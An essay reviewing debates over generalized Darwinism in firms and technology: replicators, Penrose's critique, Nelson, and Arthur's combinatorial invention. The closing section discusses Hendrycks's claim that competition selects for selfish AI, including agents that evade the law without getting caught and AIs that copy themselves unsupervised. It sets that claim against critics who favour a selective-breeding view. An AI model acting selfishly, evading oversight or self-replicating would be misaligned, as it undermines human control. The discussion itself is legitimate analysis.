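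Aldrich and colleagues expect selection to produce tolerable rather than optimal solutions, and sometimes systematic errors. Their theory therefore does not support Friedman's claim that surviving firms behave as if they maximised profit.

### Does evolution need replicators?

Some philosophers who want general Darwinian principles think replicators are too narrow a basis for them. Genes must have evolved from something simpler, so evolution began before replicators existed. Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave conclude that the distinction between replicators and interactors is sufficient for Darwinian evolution but not necessary. Godfrey-Smith prefers to speak of reproducers, a broader class that requires parents and offspring but no copied set of instructions.

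In *Overqualified*, a review of *Darwin's Conjecture*, Matt Gers (2012) objected that the book's reliance on replicators limits its generality. He counted bicycles as reproducers, since one can trace their lineages and see the designs branch between 1800 and 2000.

In their reply, Hodgson and Knudsen conceded that evolution does not require replicators and that reproducers exist in society as well as in nature. But they want principles only general enough to cover both society and nature, because a theory that covers more cases usually explains less about each. They want to explain how institutions and technologies became so complex in a few thousand years, and argue that this requires generative replicators.

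Hodgson and Knudsen also distinguish subset selection from successor selection. Subset selection only removes members, such as by closing the five weaker of ten plants. Successor selection produces new members that resemble earlier ones, as when a firm builds new plants on the model of the stronger five. They reserve the term "Darwinian evolution" for repeated rounds of successor selection, because removal can't make anything more complex.

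Hodgson and Knudsen argue that bicycles are not replicators. They joke that if readers gather male and female bicycles, then oil and polish them, the bicycles will rust without reproducing. This alone does not show that bicycles aren't replicators, since a virus left alone does not reproduce either, and Hodgson and Knudsen themselves say that every replicator depends on its surroundings. Their stronger argument is that a factory does not usually make a bicycle by copying another bicycle. It relies on drawings, tools and workers' know-how, so an explanation of why designs persist has to include these. In their view, the replicators of a technology are the relationships among people who share this knowledge, and between those people and their devices.

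### What the definitions help to explain

The replicator–interactor distinction separates two processes that people conflate when they speak loosely of industries "evolving". A firm may adopt a competitor's routine (horizontal transfer), or it may produce a spin-off that starts with some of its routines. Hodgson, in *Understanding Organizational Evolution*, cites case studies which suggest that spin-offs often preserve routines more faithfully than existing firms that imitate them. One could draw this distinction without mentioning Darwin, but Darwinian theory gives a reason to look for it, because it treats copying fidelity as essential.

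This is because copying errors accumulate. A cook who misreads a recipe spoils one meal, but a mistake in copying the recipe affects every meal made from that copy and from every later copy of it. Suppose each new plant copies the one before it and loses 5 per cent of what it copies. The tenth copy then retains 0.95¹⁰ of the original, or about 60 per cent. If all ten plants copy the original instead, each retains 95 per cent.

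Hodgson uses this argument to explain why so many firms expand by copying themselves as exactly as they can. Intel does this with its factories. Most chains impose a single template on all their outlets, and chains accounted for over a third of American retail sales according to a 2001 study. He suggests that firms arrived at the practice by trial and error, while competition removed those with worse policies. He may be right, but chains also gain from buying in bulk and from customers who want the same meal everywhere. A better test would compare chains whose branches copy the original outlet with chains whose branches copy one another. If Hodgson is right, the second kind should lose more of what made the first outlet successful.

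## The case against generalized Darwinism

Most critics of generalized Darwinism accept that firms copy one another's routines and that some firms outgrow others, but they object to calling this Darwinian evolution. Some think the comparison with biology hides what people are trying to do. Others think it adds nothing economists could test, or that firms lack something Darwin's theory needs.

### Penrose on motives

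The economist Edith Penrose made the first complaint long before the term "generalized Darwinism" existed. Her 1952 article *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* attacked Alchian's argument that the market selects firms much as nature selects organisms. Penrose thought people could hardly do without analogies that only brighten a dull description. But according to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she held that an analogy meant to explain something needs reason to believe that the two sets of events have enough in common. Penrose thought firms and organisms did not, because people run firms deliberately.

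Penrose's best argument, reproduced in the blog post *Economics and Biology* (2020), is about where competition comes from. Darwin noted that organisms tend to multiply geometrically while the numbers of each species stay roughly constant, which means that many must die. Nothing comparable ensures that people start more firms than can survive. If a town can support ten bakeries and people open them at random without regard to profit, six might open, and all six would survive, good or bad. Bad bakeries fail only if people keep opening new ones in the hope of making money. Alchian had tried to do without the profit motive, and Penrose replied that he could not explain competition without it.

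She also argued that if economists could tell which firms would survive, they would know how to make a profit. According to Gojon (2023), Alchian answered in 1953 that knowing the conditions for survival is different from knowing how to meet them in a particular case. Someone can know that a bakery must cover its costs without knowing which bread will sell. He added that the biological analogy was merely illustrative and that his hypothesis did not depend on it.

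That deals with the point about prediction but not the one about competition. A better answer is that selection doesn't strictly need a struggle for survival. The shares of Lewontin's two strains of bacteria changed even though they had more broth than they could eat. Good bakeries would likewise gain on bad ones if they opened branches faster, even in a town with room for everyone. But a baker, unlike a bacterium, has to decide to open a second shop, so the motive is still part of the explanation.

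Penrose wrote that calling innovation a chance mutation leaves it unexplained, whereas it makes sense as something people try to do. People who act on purpose can also change their surroundings. A bakery can advertise, or lobby the council to keep competitors out, instead of adapting to the customers and rules it finds.

Hodgson and Knudsen reply that intentions have causes, which a Darwinian can study, and that their theory is a generalization rather than an analogy. Levallois reports that in 1995 Penrose praised the growth of evolutionary thinking in economics, and that she told Hodgson she had revised her opinion.

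Her article also had a political side, which Levallois says later readers ignored. She feared that biological language made the growth of big firms look natural and even inevitable. She cited John D. Rockefeller, who had compared a large business to a prize rose that a grower obtains by sacrificing the buds around it. Lewontin's conditions do not support Rockefeller's moral, because they concern which kinds become more common, regardless of whether those kinds deserve to.

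### Culture's own mechanisms

The economist Ulrich Witt thinks Darwin's theory matters to economics for a different reason. His continuity hypothesis holds that natural selection produced humans and their abilities, which then started a new kind of change with its own rules. Christian Cordes, who takes a similar view, stresses that biological evolution left people with a repertoire of behaviour on which culture builds. On this view, Darwin's theory helps to explain why people buy soft drinks, since a liking for sugar evolved long before such drinks were sold, but explaining how firms came to make them requires studying learning, experiment and insight.

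Witt and two co-authors also argue that variation, selection and inheritance are not distinctively Darwinian. In the early twentieth century, Darwin's theory had several rivals in biology. Neo-Lamarckians believed that organisms inherit acquired traits. Supporters of orthogenesis believed that constraints steer variation in certain directions, and saltationists that new body plans appear in sudden jumps. All these theories were compatible with the three principles, and biologists chose between them on the details. An industry could fit any of them, so knowing that its firms vary, inherit and undergo selection doesn't tell us which theory applies. An industry in which engineers spend decades making the same part smaller looks like orthogenesis, and one remade by a single invention looks like saltation.

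In *Toward Generalized Evolutionism*, Tang (2017) distinguishes Darwin from Lamarck by the order of events. Darwin held that variation comes first and the environment then selects among the variants, whereas Lamarck held that a change in the environment produces variations suited to it. Firms in Nelson and Winter's model start to search when their profits are unsatisfactory, which is closer to Lamarck's order. Tang agrees with Hodgson and Knudsen that human intentions don't rule out an evolutionary theory, but he rejects their claim that Darwinism is the only known general framework. Even if every explanation of social change needs a Darwinian component, it may need others as well, so he prefers a looser "generalized evolutionism".

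Generalized Darwinists already call their principles necessary but never sufficient. In *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz’s Critique*, Dollimore (2013) replies to Witt and Cordes that mechanisms will of course differ between biology and society, so researchers start from the principles and add theories specific to firms.

Witt and his co-authors think this is the wrong way round. They argue that biologists started with fossils, anatomy and genetics, and only later arrived at general principles. Someone who starts with the principles may see genes in a firm because the theory has a place for them. But Nelson (2005), in *Evolutionary Social Science and Universal Darwinism*, points out that Darwin proposed his theory when almost nobody knew anything about the mechanisms of inheritance. Much of evolutionary biology since then has consisted of getting the details right,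 so in that case at least, a broad principle guided the search for its mechanism.

A fairer test is whether the principles have led to any findings about firms. Witt and his co-authors see none that go beyond what Nelson and Winter achieved with a loose analogy. Hodgson's reasoning about chains does yield a prediction, but it follows from the arithmetic of copying errors and doesn't depend on Darwin's work on species.

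### Members that change

Lewontin called selection among units variational evolution and learning within units transformational evolution. An industry of ten plants undergoes variational evolution when the weaker plants close, and transformational evolution when they learn the stronger plants' methods. *Lost in Translation*, an article in the *American Journal of Economics and Sociology*, argues against generalized Darwinism on the grounds that variational evolution dominates among organisms and transformational evolution in society. If so, a theory of selection explains the smaller part of what happens to firms.

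According to *Lost in Translation*, Hodgson and Knudsen try to close this gap by changing the meanings of words in controversial ways. They take apart the concept of Lamarckism, redefine replication and adopt the Price equation. This equation, which comes from biology, splits the change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to change between members and their successors. If average output per worker rises from 70 to 80, the equation can attribute all ten points to the growth of better firms, all ten to learning, or any mixture. It is useful for measuring the two parts, but it fits every case, so using it doesn't show that an industry is Darwinian.

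The article also objects to generative replicators, which carry instructions for developing their host. It argues that Hodgson and Knudsen end up severely restricting the role of natural selection by using these replicators to explain transformation.

Dollimore replies that learning and selection are intertwined. A firm encodes what it has learned in its routines, and competition then affects how far those routines spread. Researchers can also look for selection inside the firm, for example among the recipes at Intel. This is a legitimate answer, provided they say beforehand which population they mean, because otherwise they can find selection at some level in almost any change.

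AI models fit the variational picture more easily than firms do. A developer who fine-tunes a model can keep the old file and store the result as a new one, so improvement adds a member to the population. A firm that retrains its staff can't keep its earlier version operating alongside the new one.

### Whether firms have parents

Organizational ecology, the study of how organizations are born and die, takes almost the opposite view of firms. Michael Hannan, John Freeman and others developed it in the 1970s and 1980s and presented it as Darwinian. They held that organizations are too inert to change much, so their main features date from their founding. In their view, industries change mainly because new kinds of firm appear and old kinds close. Organizational ecologists therefore measure rates of founding, change and failure instead of studying how managers decide.

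Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz have argued since 2009 that organizational ecology is not a Darwinian theory. They object first to how organizational ecologists define a population, as the set of organizations that share a certain form, such as all restaurants with table service. Under that definition, a restaurant that switches to self-service leaves the population, and if every restaurant switched, the population would vanish rather than evolve. Biologists define populations by descent and interbreeding, so a lineage can lose any trait and still be the same lineage. Birds, for instance, belong to the dinosaur lineage although they look very little like most dinosaurs.

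Descent also gives biological populations two features that similarity alone can't. Later generations resemble the successful organisms of earlier ones, because those were their parents. And since few genes enter from outside, a useful novelty has time to spread before others dilute it. Reydon and Scholz (2014), in *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*, find neither feature in a set of similar firms.

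They also don't think that the concepts of replicators and interactors solve the problem. They accept that routines might be replicators, but in biology an interactor's success multiplies its replicators because the interactor reproduces. They write that firms "do not breed at all" and that there is no reason to expect a firm's routines to go mainly to other firms of the same kind. They don't rule out a Darwinian theory of organisations, but they put the burden of proof on those who want one.

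Dollimore concedes that a population defined by a fixed form can't evolve. She concludes only that organizational ecology is incomplete, since it assumes that organisations persist and reproduce their structures but doesn't explain how. Routines would supply the missing inheritance. In a second reply, *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*, Dollimore (2013) objects that Reydon and Scholz require firms to match biology too closely. Biologists struggle to say where one species ends and another begins, partly because organisms reproduce in different ways.

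She also gives examples of firms with parents. Employees leave to found spin-offs and take routines with them, and franchises follow the parent's formula. She treats mergers as a form of mating, but this is her weakest example because a merger usually leaves one firm where there were two. Merging two AI models, by contrast, leaves both parents in existence.

The spin-offs and franchises refute the claim that firms never reproduce. Reydon and Scholz could still reply that a few families of firms don't make a population, and neither side says what proportion of an industry's firms descend from others in it. But Reydon and Scholz's demand for a population with few outside influences may be too strict, because bacteria take up genes from unrelated species and still evolve. Descent is easier to trace among openly released AI models than among firms, since many come with a record naming the model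 they derive from.

### Nelson's broad version

Richard Nelson might have been expected to side with Hodgson and Knudsen, who built on his and Winter's work. Instead he distinguishes two versions of what the biologist Richard Dawkins named Universal Darwinism. The narrow version looks for close counterparts of genes and organisms in human culture. The broad version says only that culture changes through variation and selective retention, and leaves the mechanisms open, as Darwin had to. Nelson accepts the broad version and rejects the narrow one. He names four differences between biological evolution and the evolution of culture, in which he includes science, technology and business practice:

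1. **Purpose.** People use intelligence and argument both to create variants and to choose among them. Engineers consider many aircraft designs, then test a few in simulations and wind tunnels, so much of the variation never leaves the drawing board.
2. **Selection criteria.** What people keep seldom depends directly on who survives or reproduces. A scientist can drop a theory and carry on working, and a firm with poor methods can change them.
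3. **Collective character.** A culture is something a group shares, with institutions to maintain it, and is more than the sum of its members' traits.
4. **Looser ties.** An organism either has a gene or lacks it. People can know a technique slightly or well, half believe in it, and give it up.

Engineers and scientists pursue different ideas, and nobody knows beforehand which will succeed. Change is therefore not planned, and Nelson agrees with Campbell that novelties are partly blind. He also grants that where competition is strong, business practices resemble genes and firms resemble organisms. But competition is often weak, and schools, hospitals and laboratories are not usually trying to make a profit.

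The mechanisms also differ from one part of culture to another, as Nelson's comparisons show:

| | Testing before use | What decides success | How well it copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Researchers weigh rival explanations before pursuing one | The judgement of the scientific community | Broadly well, though some experiments are hard to repeat |
| Technology | Extensive analysis, simulation and prototypes | Usefulness, largely through competition among firms | Often with considerable fidelity |
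| Business practice | Very little, so firms learn mostly by trying it | Profit in principle, but its effect on profit is hard to measure | Often poorly |

Nelson sees dramatic improvement in many technologies but less consistent improvement in how people run businesses. Judging by the table, the reason may be that technologies are easier to test. A team that can test a wing in a wind tunnel quickly finds out whether it works, but a firm that reorganises its sales department may never know whether that was what raised its profits.

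Nelson is wary of the words "replicator" and "interactor" but does not reject them, writing that neither "would have been my first choice". He is comfortable speaking of replication in science and technology, but he thinks that in business the word hides how much effort teaching takes and how imperfect the result is. He also thinks it suggests that a practice lasts once newcomers have learned it, although the people who already know it must keep believing in it. He worries that "interactor" directs attention to the competitors and away from the standards by which people judge their methods. He adds that a process can be evolutionary even if practices are unstable, but selection then has to keep removing harmful deviations as well as testing new ideas.

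These reservations led to an exchange in 2007, which Levallois quotes. Nelson wanted theory to grow out of close attention to what happens in an economy. Hodgson and Knudsen replied that it was sounder to start with a theory that captures the main features and derive testable hypotheses from it. Levallois doubts that analytical arguments will resolve the disagreement.

### Evidence that could change minds

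Some of the dispute is about words. Tang prefers "evolutionism" to "Darwinism", and no evidence about firms could settle that choice. But each side also makes assumptions that researchers can check.

Generalized Darwinism requires that new plants and firms resemble the ones they came from because of copying. Resemblance alone doesn't prove this, since two restaurants may wash their pans the same way because the health inspector insists on it. Shared details that serve no purpose are better evidence. If a new chip plant is painted the same colour as an old one, and the colour makes no difference to the chips, somebody probably copied it. Nelson's doubts about replicators in business would look weaker if such details survived many rounds of copying, and stronger if they soon disappeared and useful practices turned up just as often in firms with no connection to the original.

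Another question is how much of an industry's change comes from selection. *Lost in Translation* would be wrong about an industry if records of individual firms showed that most of its improvement came from better firms displacing worse ones. If most of it came from firms improving themselves, that would count most against organizational ecology, which assumes that firms hardly change. Hodgson and Knudsen could still appeal to selection among routines inside firms, but they would have to show that managers had several routines in use and dropped the worse ones, rather than working out a single new routine on paper.

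Reydon and Scholz's objection depends on how firms descend from one another. Researchers could examine this by tracing the founders of every new firm in an industry to their previous employers and comparing the old and new firms' routines. If most founders came from within the industry, and their firms resembled the parent firms more than other firms, Reydon and Scholz would have the reproductive community they ask for. If founders came from many different backgrounds and combined routines from several industries, descent would look more like a net than a tree, and Dollimore's spin-offs would be exceptions. Nelson's broad version would fit either result because it requires only variation and selective retention.

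## New technologies as combinations of old ones

Firms in Nelson and Winter's model innovate mostly by finding techniques similar to their own. This describes how a company improves a familiar product, but some inventions seem to have no predecessor in their own field. The economist W. Brian Arthur argued in his 2009 book *The Nature of Technology* that people create such inventions by combining existing technologies, and that variation and selection only improve them afterwards. He calls this combinatorial evolution.

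Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, credits the idea that new technologies combine old ones to a group of American writers of the 1920s and 1930s and, before them, to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. But he complains that their theories cannot explain a particular invention, such as radar, because they are too vague about how an inventor arrives at the central idea.

### Components, phenomena and needs

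Arthur defines a technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose. Each of its parts also has a purpose, so each part is a technology too, with parts of its own. A jet engine contains a compressor, for example, and the compressor contains a device that sets the angle of its vanes. The layers can go five or six deep. An inventor can therefore start from things that already work, provided they fit together. Arthur's essay *Where Darwin doesn't fit* gives the example of the Global Positioning System, which calculates a position from the time signals take to travel between it and four or more satellites. The system combines satellites, atomic clocks, computer chips and radio equipment, all of which existed before it.

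Every technology also exploits some effect, usually a natural one. Arthur calls the effect a phenomenon and the idea of using it a principle. For example, the fall in air pressure with altitude is a phenomenon, and the idea of using it to measure altitude is a principle. He counts a technology as radically new only if it uses a principle new to its purpose. By this test, James Watt's steam engine was an improvement on Thomas Newcomen's, because it added a separate condenser but kept the principle. Radar was an invention, because it found aircraft by their radio echoes, whereas earlier devices detected the sound they made. Radar's designers still needed existing transmitters and receivers to use this phenomenon.

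Technologies create needs as well as meeting them. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project had to separate two forms of uranium to make an atomic bomb. Some of its methods used a uranium gas that corroded the seals in pumps and pipes, so engineers made seals from Teflon, a new plastic. Nobody had needed such seals until engineers tried to pump that gas. Needs can also disappear, as blacksmiths found when people stopped travelling by horse.

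### From the piston engine to the jet

Arthur's favourite example is the jet engine. In the 1920s, aircraft designers realised that planes could fly faster in the thin air at high altitudes. But piston engines had trouble drawing in enough oxygen there, and propellers had less air to push against. A jet engine works on a different principle, pushing the plane forward by expelling gas backward. According to STIAS, a South African research institute, Arthur said in a talk that no modification can turn one kind of engine into the other. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, the path between them lacks continuity.

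Frank Whittle, one of the two inventors of the jet engine, was looking for a light engine that would work in thin air. In 1929 he considered rockets, a rotating nozzle, a turbine driving a propeller, and a piston engine driving a fan inside a duct. He borrowed all of these from technologies with other uses. He then thought of replacing the piston engine in the last design with a turbine. The turbine would drive the compressor, and the exhaust would propel the plane.

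This supports Arthur's account of where the parts came from, but it also shows that Whittle's last step was quite small, a change to one component of a design that still contained a piston engine. He could do this because he was working in his head, where a design doesn't have to fly before it leads to the next one, whereas an animal's ancestors all had to survive long enough to reproduce. That seems a better way to state the difference from biology than saying that no series of modifications could have led to the jet.

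Much of Whittle's work came after he had the idea. His combustion chambers overheated and lost their shape, and soot clogged the fuel vaporisers. Arthur describes invention as a recursive process in which solving one problem may raise others, and which continues until existing parts can solve those that remain. Gary Starkweather's laser printer, for example, used a laser to draw pages on a copier drum. Because the laser was too heavy to swing back and forth thousands of times a second, he kept it still and moved the beam with a rotating, many-sided mirror. The mirror's sides then had to line up more precisely than anyone could afford to machine them, so he designed a lens that corrected the errors.

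Arthur does accept that variation and selection improve existing technologies, and that some chemists invent by testing random combinations. He also accepts a version of variation and selection for institutions that nobody designed, such as trading arrangements. Many business routines have no designer either, so Nelson and Winter could be right that routines evolve by variation and selection even if Arthur is right about how jet engines were invented.

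### A simulation with logic circuits

Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, tested whether combination could build complicated things from almost nothing. Their technologies were logic circuits, which turn inputs of 1s and 0s into outputs of 1s and 0s. The starting component was a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1. The computer then repeated these steps:

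1. It picked up to 12 components from the NAND gates, the constants 0 and 1, and any circuits it had already kept.
2. It wired them together at random.
3. It compared the result with a fixed list of needs, which ran from simple logical functions to adding two 8-bit numbers (numbers of eight binary digits).
4. It kept the new circuit if this came closer to meeting a need than any existing circuit, or did the same job at lower cost.
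5. It treated the kept circuit as a single component from then on, and substituted it for the circuit it had beaten.

If the computer connects one input of a NAND gate to the constant 1, the gate reverses its other input and so acts as a NOT circuit. A NAND followed by a NOT is an AND circuit. Once the computer has stored the AND circuit, it can reuse it as a single component without having to find that wiring again.

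Within 250,000 steps, the basic version produced circuits that add two 4-bit numbers, test whether two 4-bit numbers are equal, and apply AND to eight inputs, though not all in the same run. Arthur, in *An Experiment in Evolution*, describes long periods of little progress that ended when a key circuit appeared. A full adder, which adds two bits and a carry, might appear after 32,000 steps, soon followed by circuits that add longer numbers. Better circuits also made older ones obsolete, and sometimes the parts used to build them.

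The most impressive result was an 8-bit adder. It has 16 inputs, which can take 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different settings, and 9 outputs, which allow 2⁹ = 512 different answers to each. That makes 512⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible functions, or more than 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴, only one of which adds correctly. Random wiring, without simpler circuits as stepping stones, would have had practically no chance of finding it. Arthur and Polak's knowledge of adders also helped, because they had first cut the list of needs to those they thought useful for building one. With the shorter list, the computer found an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps, while some runs with the full list took over 675,000 steps to find even a 4-bit one.

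Arthur and Polak then removed the full adder from the shorter list of needs. The computer did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. Replacing the intermediate needs with arbitrary functions of the same size also gave worse results. Simple circuits helped only if they met a need of their own and were useful parts for harder circuits. Arthur infers that radar might not have developed if nobody had wanted radio.

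The simulation is good evidence that combination can build complexity, but it is weak evidence against a Darwinian explanation, because the computer wired parts together blindly and kept whatever scored better. The computer also rewarded partial success. For example, one circuit got two of the three output digits of a 2-bit adder right, and the computer later added wiring that corrected the third. Arthur and Polak compare their result with work by the biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues, who found that complex features could evolve only if simpler functions were useful first. Because the list of needs was fixed, the simulation could not test whether technologies create new needs.

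### Two centuries of patents

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) uses US patents from 1790 to 2010 to study how inventions combine technologies. Examiners label what is new in each patent with one or more of about 161,000 technology codes, such as the code for using certain superconductors in measurement. The paper treats each code as a technology and each set of codes as a combination.

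Suppose the first two patents carry the codes A and AB, and the next three carry AB, CDE and E. The third patent reuses a known combination, while the fourth and fifth introduce new ones. Over the whole period, about 60 per cent of patents introduced a new combination and 40 per cent reused an old one, and these shares hardly changed. Inventions also became more complex. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had a single code, compared with about 12 per cent at the end of the period.

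New codes became rare after about 1870, while patents and combinations continued to multiply. Youn and colleagues conclude that almost all later invention has come from combining existing technologies. The slowdown may be partly an artefact, because the Patent Office also applies each new code to older patents. A code introduced in 1950 can date from 1880 in the data if it fits a patent from that year.

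The figures are also a limited test of Arthur's theory because US law allows only one invention per patent, so nobody can patent a whole jet engine, only its components. The data are therefore better evidence of how people invent parts than of how they arrive at a new principle. We also can't tell from a new set of codes whether the inventor reasoned towards it or stumbled on it.

*On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) models how fast technology should grow through combination and compares the results with US patents filed between 1835 and 2010. If inventions arise from pairs of earlier ones, and every pair is equally promising, then doubling the number of inventions makes new ones appear about four times as fast. If the first doubling takes 50 years, the next takes 25 and the one after that 12.5, so the number of inventions would become infinite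 after 100 years. The model therefore also allows for ageing, which makes older inventions less likely to be used again. Youn and colleagues' data fit this in one respect, since technologies that had been available for longer were not used more often.

### Biology also recombines

Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, calls both combination and the capture of new phenomena "not at all Darwinian", but organisms also combine. Sexual reproduction mixes two parents' genes in every generation, bacteria take up genes from one another, and the complex cells of animals and plants began as a union of simpler ones. Kell and Lurie-Luke (2015), in *The virtue of innovation*, compare incremental innovation with mutation and disruptive innovation with recombination, so in their view both fit an evolutionary account.

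In 2009 Arthur called combination in biology "present but rare", but in the later talk that STIAS reported, he granted that most of biology's major transitions were combinations. Technologies can still combine more distant parents than organisms can. An engineer can put an atomic clock in a satellite, but a bird can't acquire a bat's wing. This is one reason family trees of technologies are hard to draw. Many inventions, though, combine closely related technologies. Youn and colleagues found that about half of recent patents with several codes drew all of them from one broad class of technology. Even the patent for recombinant DNA, a breakthrough, drew 20 of its 24 codes from a single class.

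The biologist Andreas Wagner and the writer William Rosen argued in *Spaces of the Possible* (2014) that there is no real barrier between biological and technological innovation. They listed nine features that the two share, including trial and error, borrowing between lineages, similar solutions with independent origins, and bursts of change after long quiet periods. They explained these features by describing all possible designs as a space that both organisms and inventors search. Arthur and Polak's circuits are consistent with this account, since they appeared in bursts and many different wirings could do the same job. But two searches can produce similar patterns even if one is guided by far more knowledge of where to look.

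In his 1988 book *The Evolution of Technology*, the historian George Basalla described technology as evolving. According to *books* (2012), a blog post comparing his book with Arthur's, Basalla and Arthur agree that every invention has ancestors, and both reject the story of the gifted inventor whose idea arrives complete, such as Watt watching a kettle boil. Ziman (1996), in *The industrial evolution*, points to museum displays of bicycles, stone axes and fossil horses, each of which shows a series of similar objects changing over time. Such a series is good evidence of gradual improvement, but it doesn't explain where the first object came from.

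Arthur's objection to theories like Basalla's is that radar did not emerge from random variation in the radio circuits of the 1930s. This is true, but variation need not be random, as Godfrey-Smith remarked. If ideas are the replicators, as Joel Mokyr prefers, then an inventor who joins two technologies is recombining ideas, and the combination is tested afterwards.

### How blind inventors are

Researchers disagree about how much inventors know before they test an invention. *Universal Selection Theory* takes up Richard Dawkins's argument that cumulative blind variation and selection is the only known process that could, even in principle, produce the adapted complexity of life, and extends this kind of explanation beyond biology. Dawkins makes an exception for human products. According to *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, he sees no mystery in telescopes and watches,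 because people with foresight made them. The psychologist Ed Wasserman disagrees, and argued in a talk summarised in *Context, Consequence, Coincidence, and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* that new and creative behaviour does not require foresight.

Arthur's own cases contain plenty of blindness in Campbell's sense, meaning that nobody could yet know what would work. The Manhattan Project had four candidate methods for separating uranium, each with its supporters and sceptics, and eventually used a combination. Luck also played a part in the discovery of penicillin. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed, as others had before him, that a mould stopped bacteria from growing. Fleming added the idea of using it as a treatment, but a usable drug took another 13 years and a team of biochemists.

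But these people used existing knowledge to narrow their search. Each of the four methods rested on known physics, which had already ruled out countless others. Kary Mullis, who invented the polymerase chain reaction for copying DNA, said that every step had been done before, yet only someone used to working with DNA was likely to see how the steps fitted together. Youn and colleagues also found that inventors return to known combinations far more often than they would if they searched at random. That doesn't prove foresight, since inventors might stay near whatever worked last time, as organisms do.

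Arthur and his critics therefore agree that tests and markets select among technologies, but disagree about where the variants come from. Their disagreement involves two questions that Arthur's examples tend to conflate. The first is whether a new technology comes from joining separate things or altering a single thing, and the second is how far knowledge directs the attempt. Arthur and Polak's computer joined things without any knowledge to direct it, while an engineer who adjusts a turbine blade may use a great deal of knowledge to alter a single thing.

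The number of failed attempts would be a reasonable measure of how much an inventor's knowledge helps. The computer needed tens or hundreds of thousands of steps to find adders that an engineer could draw from a textbook. Whittle considered only a handful of schemes before he found the jet. But he is famous because he succeeded, and, as with Alchian's coin tossers, his record means little unless we know how many others tried and failed. We can't get that number from patents, because they leave out ideas that inventors abandoned before applying.

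## The dispute over evolution in AI models

People who try to predict how AI models will change also disagree about how much designers can foresee. The argument began when Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, predicted that competition between developers would produce selfish AI systems. He and his critics take many of their premises from markets, firms and earlier technologies, so evidence about those can help settle who is right.

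### Competition and selfish traits

Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become the dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to favour selfishness. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the term even to an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs, because this reduces human control.

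Hendrycks expects AI to meet Lewontin's three conditions. Models will vary because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them. Later models will resemble earlier ones because developers copy, modify or imitate existing models, and reuse proven designs and data even when they train a model from scratch. Some models will spread more than others, as successful products do.

His main precedent is the web browser. Google Chrome attracted users with features such as tabs and support for video. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had an advantage because users could not remove it, but it became slow, unstable and insecure, and people stopped using it. Microsoft now concentrates on Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

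Browsers seem to meet the three conditions, but they are a poor precedent for selfishness. Users left Internet Explorer partly because it exposed them to security threats, so competition favoured the safer product. Microsoft also stayed in the market by adopting a competitor's technology, which is learning within a firm rather than selection between firms.

The history of AI itself gives Hendrycks better support. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later system, taught itself chess and could learn other games, but it was much harder to understand. Language models then acquired abilities that their makers had not predicted. Hendrycks argues that competition led developers to give up transparency for performance, and he predicts they will give up other safeguards for the same reason. He expects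 an AI agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" to do better than one told "don't break the law", because it has more options.

His inference holds only if firms that cut back on safety outgrow more careful competitors or attract imitators. The move away from Deep Blue's methods is only partial evidence for this. Developers accepted less transparency in exchange for much better performance, but they might not give up a safeguard that customers want. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points to the opposite trend, citing Will Rinehart's argument that newer models score better on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) and that competition gives companies a reason to improve alignment tools. Both trends may be real, since a model can behave better in tests while becoming harder to understand.

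### Who does the selecting

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The conditions cover any selection, including a breeder's, whereas Hendrycks's conclusion about selfishness holds only for blind selection. Dog breeding meets all three conditions, yet many breeders have produced meek, obedient animals by refusing to breed from aggressive ones. Predicting which traits will spread therefore requires knowing who or what does the selecting.

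Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's dimensions to argue that change becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. Engineers can direct which variants arise, and people can direct which survive. Control over survival matters more, because even random variation will yield docile models if people keep only the docile ones.

Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, which they define as human control of reproduction. A domesticated AI can still be dangerous, as dogs bred for fighting are. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral", meaning that they copied themselves and competed without supervision. They disagree with him about whether competition in a market is more like natural selection in the wild or selective breeding by humans.

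Competition could undermine the breeders' control even if every breeder is human. If each developer drops one safety check to keep up with the others, the industry may reach a result that no developer wanted. Boudry and Friederich take this possibility seriously and look at how other dangerous technologies fared under competition.

### Aviation and nuclear energy

Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Boudry and Friederich credit better physics and engineering, national and international regulation, and customers who care about safety. Airlines publish their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly. Those that let standards slip can lose a lot of money. After the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

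Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy generated, even counting its accidents. Some early critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, provided that customers, regulators and liability laws reward safety.

These cases show that competition does not always erode safety, but Hendrycks does not claim that it always does. They are weaker evidence that competition itself improves safety. Pan Am's bankruptcy is an example of selection between firms, but existing firms learn through better engineering and accident investigations. The effects of regulation are also hard to separate from those of competition, especially in nuclear energy, where some analysts whom Boudry and Friederich cite think the rules became strict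 enough to hold the industry back. A better test would compare firms that sell the same technology under similar competition but different safety rules.

An air crash also kills the airline's own customers and is widely reported. Customers have less reason to stop buying a product whose harm falls on strangers or takes years to appear. The precedent therefore applies best to AI failures that users notice and can trace to a particular developer.

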